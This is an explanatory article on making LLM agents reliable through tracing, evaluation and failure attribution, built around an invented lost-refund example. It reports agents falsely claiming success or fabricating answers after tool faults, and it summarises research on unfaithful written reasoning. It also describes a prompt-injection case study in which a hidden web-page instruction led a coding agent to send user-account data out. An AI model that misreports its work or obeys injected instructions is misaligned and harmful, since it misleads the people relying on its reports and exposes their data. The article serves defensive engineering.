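# How observability, evaluation and failure discovery each contribute to the reliability of LLM agents

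## What tool-using agents do, how they fail and what reliability means

A large language model agent is software in which a language model works toward a goal over several steps, calling tools such as a database query or a payment service and reading the results. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, process insurance claims and diagnose faults in their own computer systems. Because agents can act through these tools, their mistakes can affect databases and bank accounts, and engineers now put considerable work into making agents reliable.

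That engineering draws on three kinds of work. Observability means recording what an agent did in enough detail to reconstruct the run afterwards. Evaluation means scoring the agent against criteria set in advance. Failure discovery means searching for ways the agent can fail that no existing test or alert covers. Several commercial products bundle recording and scoring, but whether a team that does one kind of work well has mostly covered the other two depends on how agents work and the particular ways they fail.

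### The agent loop

Nearly every agent runs on the same cycle. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program puts the user's request in a prompt, together with standing instructions and a description of the available tools, and sends the prompt to the model. The model responds with either a message for the user or a request to call a tool with particular inputs. If it requests a tool, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model produces a message with no further tool request, which ends the turn and returns control to the user.

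Engineers call the software around the model the harness. It supplies the agent's instructions, tools and any memory, and it runs the loop. It also does things the user never sees. For example, a model can take in only so much text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, the Codex harness replaces it with a condensed version. Because changing either the harness or the model can change how the agent behaves, Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two together as what is being tested.

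The basic loop ends when the model writes a message, and no step in the loop checks that message against the state of the world.

### A refund that never happened

Suppose an online shop has put an agent in charge of refunds. A customer writes that her headphones arrived broken and asks for her $120 back. The agent looks up the order and calls the payment tool with the correct order number and amount. The tool returns "success", but the request gets lost and the payment system never records a refund. The agent reads "success" and tells the customer that her money is on its way.

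Every step looks fine because the agent chose the right tool, used it correctly and reported what the tool returned. The failure is visible only in the outcome, which is the actual state of the environment after the run, not the agent's account of it.

The case is invented, but the pattern is common. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls it false success and gives the example of an airline agent that announces a refund of $686 when the database has no record of one. Advani's main data came from tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations in which a program checks the final state of the database after each run. Of 1,730 failed runs across eight families of models, 616 ended with the agent claiming to have done something it had not. Another 753 ended honestly, with the agent admitting that it could not complete the task, asking before going further,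 or passing the customer to a person. The remaining 361 were unclear. Advani classified the closing messages by matching text patterns, and human readers agreed with the classification in 91.5% of a sample of 200.

False success made up 45–48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the current state independently. Advani does not conclude that independent checking reduces false success, because the telecom figure comes from a single domain and 15 cases.

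The headphones case is, if anything, harder to detect than Advani's, because the record of tool calls supports the agent's claim and only the payment ledger contradicts it. In Advani's case, a careful reader could see that the record contradicts the claim.

### Why agents fail differently from ordinary software

A conventional refund script has the same weakness. If the payment service returns a false "success", the script will also treat the refund as complete. But the script's author decided in advance what each return code should trigger, and the script follows those rules every time. An agent generates each response from the text in its context, so it fails differently from a script.

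A run can fail without raising an error. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents with deliberately broken tools. Across 2,100 runs, between 6% and 26% of runs, depending on the agent, ended in a wrong answer stated as fact. The kind of fault mattered more than the choice of model. When the operating system refused access to a file, 78% of runs ended with the agent honestly reporting no result. When a tool returned incomplete but plausible data, 38% ended in a fabricated answer. In one run, the agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. A payment tool that returns "success" for a lost refund is much more like the incomplete table than the inaccessible file, because nothing in its output suggests a fault.

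Checking each action does not stop agents from claiming success when they have failed. *RUIBench* (2026) put two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, in charge of robots and found that 82.1% and 70.9% of their failed attempts, respectively, ended with the agent declaring the job done. The agents often had evidence of the failure, since a separate model recognised most of the false claims from only the last images the agent had received. Reporting failed actions back to the agent reduced false declarations a little, but an agent can carry out every action successfully and still fail at the task. Making the agent check the result seems to help more. In *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), which tested agents on computer-aided design, 22 of 156 attempts were silent failures when the agent answered in one go. The number fell to 5 when the agent had to measure its work before claiming success.

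Errors also carry forward. Each tool result goes into the prompt for the next step, so the agent treats a false result at step three as fact at step four. Suppose the customer returns to the same conversation a week later to ask where her money is. The prompt still contains the line "success", so the agent has good reason to tell her again, wrongly, that the refund went through and to decline to issue another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced this kind of spread through 95 failed runs and found a median of five recorded hops between the origin of an error and its visible symptom, so the place where the symptom appears is usually the wrong place to start debugging.

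Finally, runs of the same request can vary because a model normally picks each piece of its output by weighted chance. Different text can lead to a different tool call, and then to a different plan. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) compared repeated runs piece by piece and found that they often diverge within the first few percent of the text, and that these small differences then grow into different strategies. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another. This variation also makes debugging harder, because an engineer who reruns a failed conversation may not see the failure again.

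### What reliability means

The most useful definition of reliability that covers these failures comes from outside AI. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked at how engineers in aviation, nuclear power, car-making and process control judge whether a system is dependable. They found four recurring concerns and applied them to agents.

- **Consistency** is whether the agent behaves the same way when it runs repeatedly under identical conditions. Ten customers with the same broken headphones and the same order history should get the same decision. Rabanser and colleagues also count the path the agent takes and the resources it uses, since a process that changes every time is hard to audit and hard to budget for.
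- **Robustness** is whether performance holds up when conditions depart from the normal. The payment service times out, a database field changes its name, or the customer writes "I want my money back" where the test cases all said "refund".
- **Predictability** is whether the agent can recognise when it is likely to fail. An agent whose stated confidence drops when a refund is doubtful gives the shop a reason to check. One that is equally sure of everything does not.
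- **Safety** is how bad the consequences are when a failure does occur. Refunding $120 a day late is a nuisance; refunding $12,000 is something else.

Each of the four has its own measurements, which need repeated runs and deliberately altered conditions.

Rabanser and colleagues use "safety" more narrowly than most writing about AI does, to mean that harm is bounded when an agent fails at legitimate work. Their definition covers only natural variation and accidental faults. They leave out deliberate attacks, such as a customer hiding instructions in an order note to trick the agent into paying. They also don't address whether an agent's goals and values are the right ones, and acknowledge that an agent could score well on all four dimensions and still pursue something its users do not want.

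Separating reliability from ability leaves another gap in the definition. An agent that turns down every refund request, including valid ones, is perfectly consistent. The four dimensions therefore make sense only alongside a measure of how often the agent is right.

Most tests report the average success rate, which can hide important differences between agents. Suppose two refund agents each handle 100 requests and get 90 right. One fails every time a request involves a gift card, so the shop can send those cases to a person and let the agent handle the rest. The other fails on ten requests at random and will fail on a different ten next week, so the shop can do little except check everything. The average also doesn't show whether the failures are clumsy apologies or payments to the wrong account, and it comes from test conditions that may never recur once the payment provider updates its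 software. In the customer-service tests that Rabanser and colleagues ran, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation across all models.

### Three questions about one refund

Observability, evaluation and failure discovery can now be told apart by the question each one answers.

Observability shows what happened in a particular run, mainly through the trace, which is the run's record of messages, tool calls and tool results. Suppose an engineer at the shop has the trace for the headphones, and someone has linked it to the payment ledger. She can see that the agent requested the refund, the tool returned "success" and no refund followed. From this one case she can't tell whether the failure affects one customer in ten or one in fifty thousand, or whether the agent is also sending other customers' refunds to expired cards.

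Evaluation measures how often the agent meets a stated criterion. It needs a task, which is a test case with defined inputs and conditions for success, and a grader, which is the code, model or person that scores each attempt. In Anthropic's sample test of a support agent handling a refund, the graders check that the refund appears as processed, that the agent verified the customer's identity, that the amount stayed within $100, and that the conversation finished within ten turns. A language model also judges the agent's tone. If the shop runs 200 such tasks and the agent passes 194, the pass rate is 97%, but someone will have to read the six failed attempts to learn what went wrong. The tests also cover only the problems their designers thought of. If the payment tool in the test environment is a simple stand-in that always records the refund, the lost-refund fault cannot occur there, and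 the agent could get a perfect score even while real customers lose money every day.

Failure discovery is the search for failure modes that nobody has listed. A failure mode is a way of going wrong that recurs across many runs, as distinct from a single bad run. *ProbeLLM* (2026) draws this distinction for language models in general. *ProbeAgent* (2026) extends the search to agents by building new tasks that keep the suspected trigger and change the surroundings, to see whether the failure recurs. At the shop, such a search might reveal that the agent accepts any tool's "success" message without checking the underlying record, whether for refunds, exchanges or address changes, and that nobody had a test for this. Because the search targets failures, it finds more of them than ordinary customers meet, so it can't be used to estimate how often they occur in normal use. It also doesn't establish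 what happened to the woman with the headphones, whose case may have had a different cause.

Observability, evaluation and failure discovery overlap in practice. People come across new failure modes while reading traces, and graders often run on recorded conversations. The distinction still matters when a team decides what it can conclude from its evidence, because a complete set of traces doesn't provide an estimate of risk, and an agent can score well on an incomplete set of tests.

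### What teams reported doing

The best account of everyday practice is *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which combined interviews on 20 deployed agents with a survey of practitioners. The survey received 306 valid responses, covering everything from research prototypes to retired systems, but its main results rest on the 86 responses about systems in production or a pilot. The paper's abstract at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference gives only the 86.

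Its headline findings describe rather cautious engineering: 68% of the agents execute at most ten steps before a person intervenes, 70% rely on instructions to an off-the-shelf model without further training, and 74% use human evaluation. The samples behind these percentages differ and are fairly small, because every survey question was optional. The first comes from 60 survey answers, the second from 14 of the 20 interview cases, and the third from 31 survey answers. The abstract says that teams "depend primarily" on human evaluation, but the survey question let people tick several methods, so the 74% shows only that they use it. About half (52%) also used a language model as a judge, and all the interviewed teams that did so paired it with human review. Three quarters of the interviewed teams had no fixed set of test tasks with expected results.

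The study identified reliability as the main difficulty. It defines reliability as consistently correct behaviour over time, whereas Rabanser and colleagues separate reliability from correctness. The survey offers limited support for the ranking, because 38% of 29 respondents put "core technical performance" first, and that category also includes speed, scale and computing resources. The interviews are more convincing because they show what teams gave up for reliability. Sixteen of the 20 teams had the agent follow a workflow that people had laid out beforehand. Some let the agent read but never write, or confined it to a copy of the real system until its work had passed checks.

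The sample leans toward people the researchers knew or met at events about agents. The last interview was in November 2025, so the ten-step limits may well have loosened since. The reliance on human approval is more interesting for a refund agent. A person who approves each refund before the agent calls the payment tool will catch a wrong amount or a customer who is not entitled to the money. But the same person would have approved the headphones refund, because the request was correct and the failure came after it.

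## What tracing records and what it leaves out

When the customer writes back to say that no money has arrived, the engineer who investigates will start with the trace. How much she learns depends on which operations the shop's developers chose to record, whether they chose to keep the text of conversations, and what share of runs they chose to store.

### How a run becomes a trace

The agent loop produces no trace unless developers add instrumentation, which is code that records when an operation starts, when it ends and what the outcome was. They can write it by hand around each tool or install a library that adds most of it for them. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes such a library for agents written in Python. It replaces each of the agent's public methods with a wrapper. The wrapper writes a "start" record with a summary of the inputs, runs the original method, and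 then writes a second record with the duration and either a summary of the result or the error. The library also records prompts and replies, and it patches common database and web-request libraries to record calls to outside systems. The paper describes the overhead as low but reports no measurement of it.

A span is the record of one timed operation. It carries its own identifier, the identifier of the trace it belongs to and the identifier of its parent, which is the operation that started it. Software can use these to rebuild the run as a tree even when the spans arrive out of order from several machines. If a program doesn't pass the trace identifier to the next program it calls, the second program's spans appear as a separate trace. Web requests have a standard way to pass the identifier, but child processes, such as a build tool started by a shell or tests started by that build tool,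 do not yet have a settled one. In September 2026 OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose data formats many observability products accept, was still asking for help to stabilise a method for them.

A trace often covers a single request to the agent. The customer's first message and her question a week later would then be in separate traces, and only a shared conversation identifier would connect them. If the shop manages its own chat history, its developers may have to add that identifier themselves.

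Finished spans go to an exporter, which usually sends them in batches to a database where engineers can search them. If the export fails, AgentTrace writes the spans to a local file, and it never lets a recording problem stop the agent. This is sensible for customers, but an agent can then keep issuing refunds while its records go missing. OpenTelemetry warned in November 2026 that an empty dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting.

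### The refund as a tree of spans

Spans from different products are hard to compare unless they use the same names. OpenTelemetry publishes a shared vocabulary for this, its semantic conventions for generative AI. Under those conventions, the headphones run looks roughly like this:

```
invoke_agent refund_agent
├── chat support-model             finish reason: tool_calls
├── execute_tool lookup_order
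├── chat support-model             finish reason: tool_calls
├── execute_tool issue_refund
└── chat support-model             finish reason: stop
```

The top span covers the whole run. Each `chat` span is one call to the model, and each `execute_tool` span is one use of a tool. The finish reason shows whether the model stopped to request a tool or because its reply was complete. Every span also has a start time and a duration. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* list the other details and sort them by whether instrumentation should record them by default.

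| Span | Recorded as standard, where available | Recorded only if developers opt in |
|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent` | Agent name, identifier and version; conversation identifier; token counts | Standing instructions; messages |
| `chat` | Provider; model requested and model that answered; token counts; finish reason | Full prompt; reply; tool definitions |
| `execute_tool` | Tool name; call identifier; type of error, if there was one | Inputs to the tool; result it returned |

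The right-hand column matters most to the engineer. With the default settings, she can open the `issue_refund` span and see that the agent called the tool and that the call took perhaps 400 milliseconds and raised no error. She can't see the order number, the $120, the word "success" or what the agent told the customer. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* describes the same default in VS Code Copilot, a coding assistant that exports model names, token counts and durations but leaves out prompts and tool inputs until a developer changes a setting.

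The conventions leave content out because it is bulky and often private, but they offer two ways to keep it. Developers can put the text on the spans, which the conventions describe as best suited to places such as test environments, where volume is manageable and privacy rules are easier to meet. For live systems with sensitive data or heavy traffic, the conventions recommend storing the text elsewhere and putting only a reference on the span. The shop's engineers could then look at timings and errors freely, while only a few people could open the conversations.

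The vocabulary is still changing. Greptime (2026) lists changes in every release from version 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the attribute that identifies the model provider. A dashboard that searches for the old name will find nothing in newer traces. In June 2026 OpenTelemetry moved the conventions into their own repository. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, checked that repository on 21 August and found the conventions still marked "Development", with no official release. OpenTelemetry's blog posts from 11 September to 8 October and from 29 October to 16 November announce several other releases but no release of these conventions.

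Anthropic added trace export in OpenTelemetry's format to its Claude Platform in October 2026, as a public beta, according to Smith (2026), in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*. To cover a new agent framework, engineers still have to find where to attach the instrumentation, match each operation to the right name, test the result and keep it working as the framework changes. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes an attempt to hand much of this work to a team of agents, with engineers reviewing the plan and the finished code.

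### Recording from below the application

Instrumentation inside the application records only the operations that someone wrapped. This limit is tolerable for a refund agent with two tools but serious for a coding agent that can run shell commands, because a single `execute_tool` span might not show that the command ran a downloaded script, which started four other programs and deleted a directory.

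*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by recording outside the agent's code, at two points its activity has to pass through. These are the network connection to the model and the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every request to start a program, open a file or connect to another machine. AgentSight uses eBPF, a Linux facility that lets small, safety-checked programs run inside the kernel without changes to the application.

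AgentSight hooks into the encryption library at the network connection and copies the model's prompts and responses in readable form, which gives it the agent's stated intent. In the kernel, it follows the agent's process and all its descendants and discards events from everything else on the machine. It then uses three clues to link intent to action: the action must come from a process descended from the agent, it should occur within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a model response, and its details, such as a filename or web address, may match text in that response. A second language model then reads the combined record and looks for anything suspicious.

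Zheng and colleagues go too far in describing these links as definitively causal. Timing and matching text are good clues, but an agent that starts several jobs at once could easily take two unrelated actions within the same half-second.

AgentSight increased Claude Code's running time by an average of 2.9% across three tasks. The increase was 3.4% when the agent explored a code repository, 4.9% when it wrote code and 0.4% when it compiled a project. Each figure is based on three runs with AgentSight and three without. The compilation difference was about a third of a second, which could easily be chance. The paper doesn't report what the second model costs to run.

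In the first of three case studies, the researchers planted a hidden instruction on a web page that a coding agent would visit while building a project. The agent followed it and sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model rated the sequence a likely attack because the actions made no sense for the agent's stated goal. In the second case, a research agent called a search tool with the wrong inputs, received an error and kept repeating the same call. AgentSight detected the unusual resource use, and the second model identified the loop. The third case followed six coding agents working on one project and found that locked files were making them wait for each other.

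These cases show that the method can work. They don't show how often it raises false alarms, because the reported results don't cover a large set of ordinary runs. An operator who wants to leave such a system on would need to know that rate.

In the headphones case, AgentSight would add very little. It would capture the refund request leaving the shop's machine and the "success" reply coming back, but a trace with full content already contains both. The ledger that lacks the refund entry is on a different machine, probably at a different company. OpenTelemetry's own eBPF tool, which reached version 1.0 on 30 October 2026, has a related limit. OpenTelemetry advises developers to add their own instrumentation for "business events", and a refund reaching a ledger is one.

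### Blind spots

Even a trace with every message, tool result and system call would not reveal the lost refund, because the payment tool wrongly returned "success" and only the ledger shows the error.

Coding agents raise a milder version of the same problem, because their traces include the agent's own account of its work. Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents for *From Watching to Steering*. The users complained that traces often describe actions the agent claims to have taken, with no evidence that it took them, and they preferred records of observable actions. The test program's output is much stronger evidence that all tests passed than the agent's statement that they did.

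Traces often contain little of the intermediate reasoning that many models write before they act. An engineer would naturally look to this reasoning to find out why an agent did something, but some providers return only a summary of it, or none at all. AgentTrace can log reasoning only when the model's output contains a marked passage of it. The OpenTelemetry conventions don't make more reasoning available, since they standardise how to label data that a developer can already collect.

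Even when reasoning appears in full, it may not match what drove the action. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, tested this by slipping hints into multiple-choice questions and looking at the cases in which a model changed its answer to the hinted one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. Both models are old now, and answering exam questions is different from calling tools, so the rates may not hold for current agents. But the result is enough to show that written reasoning can't be treated as a reliable account of causes. If the refund agent writes "the customer is within the 30-day window, so I will approve", the engineer should check the order date and consider that something else in the prompt may have caused the approval.

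*Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how to run and repair agents, suggests recording signals from inside the model, such as the probabilities it assigned to each piece of its output. A team can do this only if it runs the model on its own machines, which rules out most commercial models. Low probabilities might flag an uncertain answer, but they wouldn't help in the headphones example, because the agent had no reason to be uncertain.

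Even a team that opts in to recording content will usually remove or shorten some of it, as the tracing conventions allow. Shortening can remove evidence of a failure. If a tool returns only half the rows of a sales table and the trace keeps just the first twenty lines, nobody reading the trace later can tell that rows were missing. Scheduled deletion can also remove evidence. A shop that erases conversation text after 30 days can't show it to a customer who notices a missing refund on day 35.

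**Sampling.** Agent traces are large. CNCF's *Filtering and reducing AI agent telemetry with the OpenTelemetry Collector* (2026), from the foundation that hosts OpenTelemetry, describes the output of a coding agent as "a wall of text" that is expensive to store. One common way to cut the cost is to keep a random sample of runs, and for rare failures the arithmetic is discouraging. If a failure occurs in a proportion *p* of runs, the chance that a random sample of *n* traces contains at least one example is

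1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a failure occurs in 1 of every 1,000 runs, a sample of 100 traces has a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ chance, or about 9.5%, of including at least one example. To have a 95% chance, a team needs *n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or about 3,000 traces. The formula assumes that runs fail independently. If all the failures happen in one afternoon, a sample taken on another day will miss them.

Suppose the shop's agent handles 100,000 conversations a month and the team keeps 1% of the traces. If one conversation in 1,000 ends in a lost refund, about 100 customers a month lose money. On average, the team keeps one of their traces, and there is a 37% chance that it keeps none. Even when it keeps one, somebody has to find it among 999 others that look the same.

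Teams can do better than random sampling by keeping every trace that contains an error or took unusually long. That works well for crashes and timeouts, but a lost refund that returns "success" is neither slow nor an error, so this rule would discard it along with the healthy runs. A better rule here would keep every trace in which the agent called the refund tool. But nobody knows at the start of a conversation whether the agent will issue a refund, so the system has to hold all the spans until the run ends before deciding which to keep.

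### Intervening while the agent is running

A trace affects a run only if a person or program reads it and acts on it. Teams can intervene if the records arrive quickly enough. The common methods for doing so all depend on a signal that someone chose beforehand.

| Control | Signal someone has to define | Effect on the headphones refund |
|---|---|---|
| Alert to an engineer | For example, over 2% of refund calls return errors | None, because the call returned no error |
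| Limit on steps or spending | A maximum number of steps, tokens or dollars | None, because the run was short and the sum was small |
| Pause for approval | For example, any refund over $100 | A person reviews the request, finds it correct and approves it |
| Stopping or steering the run | A step that a person or program judges to be wrong | None, because every step looks right |

A better alert for this failure would fire when the refund tool has returned success but the ledger has no matching entry after ten minutes. That rule takes a few lines of code, but thinking of it and getting access to the ledger are harder. The alert would still arrive after the agent had told the customer that her money was on its way, unless the shop also made the agent wait for the ledger entry before replying.

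A span usually leaves the program only after its operation has finished, and exporters often add further delay by sending spans in batches. An alert based on exported spans can bring in an engineer quickly, but it can't prevent the refund that triggered it. A control that must act before the money moves belongs in the harness, between the model's request for a tool and the tool call itself.

To measure how much timing matters, Wang and colleagues built 32 tasks in areas such as order processing and incident recovery and ran each three times. In 72 of the 96 runs, they altered one decision, for example by making the agent pick the wrong order, skip a policy check or rely on outdated information. A run passed only if the final state was correct and the agent had done nothing unsafe along the way. Changing the wrong order counted as unsafe even if the agent fixed it later, because the audit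 record was permanent.

Without intervention, 25% of runs passed, which matches the share that had no planted fault. When the system told the agent at the end of a run that it had failed, the agent repaired its mistakes, and the final state was correct in 99% of runs. But only 50% of runs were safe, the same share as without intervention, so only 50% passed. When a monitor followed the run and interrupted it at the first clear sign of trouble, 87.5% of runs were safe and 85.4% passed. Runs also averaged 12.5 steps instead of 16.1, because the agent had less damage to undo. In the runs that stayed unsafe, the agent had taken an irreversible action before the monitor's next check.

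The direction of this result is convincing because no repair after the run could raise the safety score. The size of the gain is harder to generalize to a live system. The monitor found all 72 planted faults and interrupted none of the 24 clean runs, which few real monitors will match. The faults were clear mistakes of known kinds, and the experiment tested only one model. None of the faults involved a tool falsely reporting success, which a monitor reading the agent's messages and tool results would probably have missed.

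Stopping a run throws away the work done so far, which for a coding agent can be hours of work. Yan and colleagues built a tool called VibeTrace that lets a developer go back to an earlier step in the trace, correct the agent there and continue along a new branch. It also turns successful corrections into written guidance for later tasks. On a standard set of software bugs, that guidance raised the agent's success rate from 65% to 68% and cut costs by 15.5%. These figures measure the reuse of past corrections, so they don't show how much branching helps by itself. Branching is also more limited outside coding, because a developer can restore files but can't recover a payment to the wrong customer by going back to an earlier step.

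### What a trace can support

Tracing is most useful when a fault shows up in the trace. In an invented example from Wang and colleagues, one agent checks refund eligibility and passes its answer to a second, which calls the refund service. The first agent labels a field "reason" when the next step expects "refund_reason_code". The log shows a format warning at the first agent, then a rejected request at the second. An engineer who saw only the rejection might look for the fault in the refund service. With the full trace, she can also see the earlier warning, though finding the step that caused a failure is often much harder than this.

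Traces also support audits. Months after a refund, the shop may need to show which version of the agent handled it, which model the agent used and which tools it called. The standard attributes include this information, if the team has recorded them and kept the traces. To show why the refund was allowed, the shop also needs at least the order details and the policy text the agent was given, which are recorded only if the team opts in.

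Of the four reliability properties, tracing helps most directly with consistency, mainly consistency in resource use. Traces record token counts, step counts and durations by default, so a team can see that a typical refund takes five steps and that some began taking thirty last Tuesday. Holloran (2026) warns in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* that providers count tokens differently, so a team has to convert the counts to a common basis before comparing costs across providers. Live traffic also mixes easy and hard requests, so a wide spread in cost may reflect that mix more than the agent's behavior.

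A trace doesn't establish that a run was correct. Wang and colleagues describe a medical scheduling agent whose user wants to keep an existing appointment until a new one is confirmed. The agent cancels the old appointment first and then finds no free slot. Every tool call succeeds, and the trace records the calls in the order they happened, but that order breaks the user's condition. In another of their examples, an expenses agent files a "sightseeing tour" as a conference activity and reimburses it, again with every span marked as successful. A trace with full content would contain both the receipt and the category, but a reader would still need the company's expenses policy to know that the tour was filed under the wrong category.

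## Finding the step that caused a failure

Failure attribution means identifying the step or component that caused a run to fail. A person can do this by reading the trace from the top, but that is slow when the trace is long, and since 2025 researchers have been trying to automate it with language models.

### The earliest decisive error

The lost headphones refund makes a poor first example, because the agent made no obvious mistake. Suppose instead that the customer has bought two pairs of headphones, one in March and one in June, and the run goes like this:

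1. The agent looks up her account and finds both orders.
2. It picks the March order, although she wrote that the headphones arrived last week.
3. It requests a $120 refund on the March order, and the payment tool returns "pending".
4. It checks the refund and gets back "rejected: card closed".
5. It tells her that her money is on its way.

An engineer who searches this trace for errors will find the one at step 4, where the failure first becomes visible, but the payment service worked correctly. The agent made the mistake at step 2, and step 3 only passed on the wrong order number.

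Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave this distinction the definition that most later work uses. Write Z(τ) = 1 if a run τ fails and Z(τ) = 0 if it succeeds. Take a step t where the agent made a mistake, replace that action with a correct one, leave everything before it unchanged and let the later steps follow from the correction. Call the new run τ⁽ᵗ⁾. The mistake is a decisive error if fixing it turns failure into success, and attribution looks for the earliest one:

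t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 }

If several agents share the work, the answer also names the agent that acted at t*.

In the example, the run would have succeeded if the agent had picked the June order at step 2, switched to it at step 3, or heeded the rejection at step 5 and tried again, so all three steps qualify. The definition selects step 2, but the shop might reasonably care more about step 5, where the agent told a customer the opposite of what it had just read.

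In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) instead look for the first failure from which the agent never recovers. In one trace, a web-browsing agent failed, and the agent directing it got past the problem by switching to a file-reading agent. The run later failed because of an invented file path. Zhang and colleagues had labelled the browsing failure as decisive, while Barke and colleagues chose the invented path. Scores against the two sets of labels are therefore not directly comparable.

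### Replaying a run with one step corrected

Based on this definition, developers can test a suspected step by restoring the system to its state just before the step, correcting it, and letting the agent continue to see whether it succeeds.

*TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) introduces RootSE, a set of 102 failed runs by coding agents, averaging 52 steps each. Two annotators marked the earliest decisive error in every run, with an agreement of 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. To check these labels, the annotators wrote a correction for the labelled step in 30 randomly chosen runs and resumed the agent. All 30 runs succeeded. This is good evidence that the labelled steps contributed to the failures, but weaker evidence that they were the earliest cause, because a correction from someone who understands the bug is also a strong hint, which might have made the run succeed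 if given at several other steps.

Replay is harder to interpret when runs vary. If the agent would have succeeded 40% of the time from that point without a correction, one success after the correction is weak evidence that it helped. The engineer needs to compare success rates with and without the correction. If the correction raises the rate from 40% to 80%, she needs about 23 replays of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Testing every step of a 50-step run this way would take 2,300 partial runs. Wang, Xie and Huo put the average cost of one full coding run at nearly a dollar, so diagnosing a single failure could cost more than $1,000.

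In *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, Cha, Weon and Kang (2026) try to reduce the number of replays by training a small predictor on the results of past ones. The predictor uses 13 features, such as an event's position in the flow of messages and whether later steps reuse what the event stored. On kinds of trace it had not seen, its five suggestions included 93% of the events that replay ranked as most influential, compared with 45% for five random picks. But the ranking measures how much a run changes when an event is removed, and removing a correct and necessary step also changes the run. The predictor therefore suggests events worth replaying, but someone still has to find out which of them contains a mistake.

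Replay also requires returning the environment to an earlier state. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents send emails and delete files, which rules out repeated attempts from the same point. The shop would need a test copy of its payment system, and that copy would have to be able to lose refunds as the real one does. Otherwise, almost any edit to the original headphones run will appear to work.

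Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) automated the whole procedure in *DoVer*. Their system splits a trace into separate attempts wherever the agent made a new plan. For each attempt, a model proposes a faulty step and edits the plan or an instruction, and the system reruns the agent from there. They tested it on Magentic-One, a Microsoft system in which one agent directs others that browse the web and read files. The edits turned 18% of failures into successes on one set of questions and 28% on another. The reruns confirmed or refuted between 30% and 60% of the proposed causes and left the rest undecided. The repair rates are hard to interpret without knowing how many of the failed runs would have succeeded if rerun without an edit.

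### Asking a model to name the step

Because replay takes a lot of computation, most research asks a model to find the decisive error from the trace alone. Zhang and colleagues began this work in 2025 with Who&When, a collection of 184 failed traces from teams of agents answering questions that required web browsing or file reading. An algorithm assembled the teams that produced 126 of the traces, which have at most ten steps each. The other 58 traces come from Magentic-One, a team designed by hand, and have up to 130 steps. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step in each trace.

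They then tried three strategies with GPT-4o. In "all at once", the model gets the full trace and names the agent and step responsible for the failure. In "step by step", it reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it judges to be a mistake. In "binary search", it picks the half of the trace it judges to contain the error, then repeats this on that half until one step is left. The table gives each strategy's accuracy when the model was not given the correct answer to the original question, as is usual with a live agent.

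| Strategy | Agent, short traces | Step, short traces | Agent, hand-built system | Step, hand-built system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| All at once | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Binary search | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |

Seeing the whole trace helped the model pick the responsible agent. All three strategies were worse than random guessing at finding the exact step in the short traces, and their accuracy was close to zero on the longest traces, which had more than 90 steps.

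Some of this weakness came from the prompt. Ma and colleagues numbered the steps and added a short reminder of the rules the annotators had followed. On the hand-built traces, with the correct answer supplied, these two changes raised GPT-4o's all-at-once accuracy from 6% to 24%. If a later method reports a gain of ten or fifteen points over the 2025 prompts, a better prompt could therefore account for some or all of it.

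### More structured searches

Later methods break the task into smaller judgements. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) starts with the task, the agents' roles and tools, and the wrong final answer. Before reading the steps, a model writes down how the task should proceed, so that the agent's reasoning does not influence that account. It then summarises the trace at several levels of detail, picks out suspicious steps and labels whether later ones build on them, repeat them, correct them or introduce a new error. In the two-order example, the refund request builds on the choice of order, so the search moves back from step 3 to step 2.

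FALAT keeps up to three candidate steps. For each one, an LLM judges whether correcting that step would have produced the right answer, by reasoning about the trace rather than replaying the run. FALAT then compares the selected step with the steps immediately before and after it.

On the 58 hand-built traces in Who&When, FALAT found the exact step 29.1% of the time with DeepSeek V3.2. CHIEF, an earlier method that searches a graph of causes, found it 10.3% of the time with the same model. With MiniMax 2.5, FALAT scored 25.9% and CHIEF 17.0%. The FALAT paper's introduction compares 29.1% with 17.0% as though both came from DeepSeek, but its results table lists the 17.0% under MiniMax. FALAT's gain was smaller on the short traces, where it scored 46.0% with MiniMax and CHIEF scored 37.3%.

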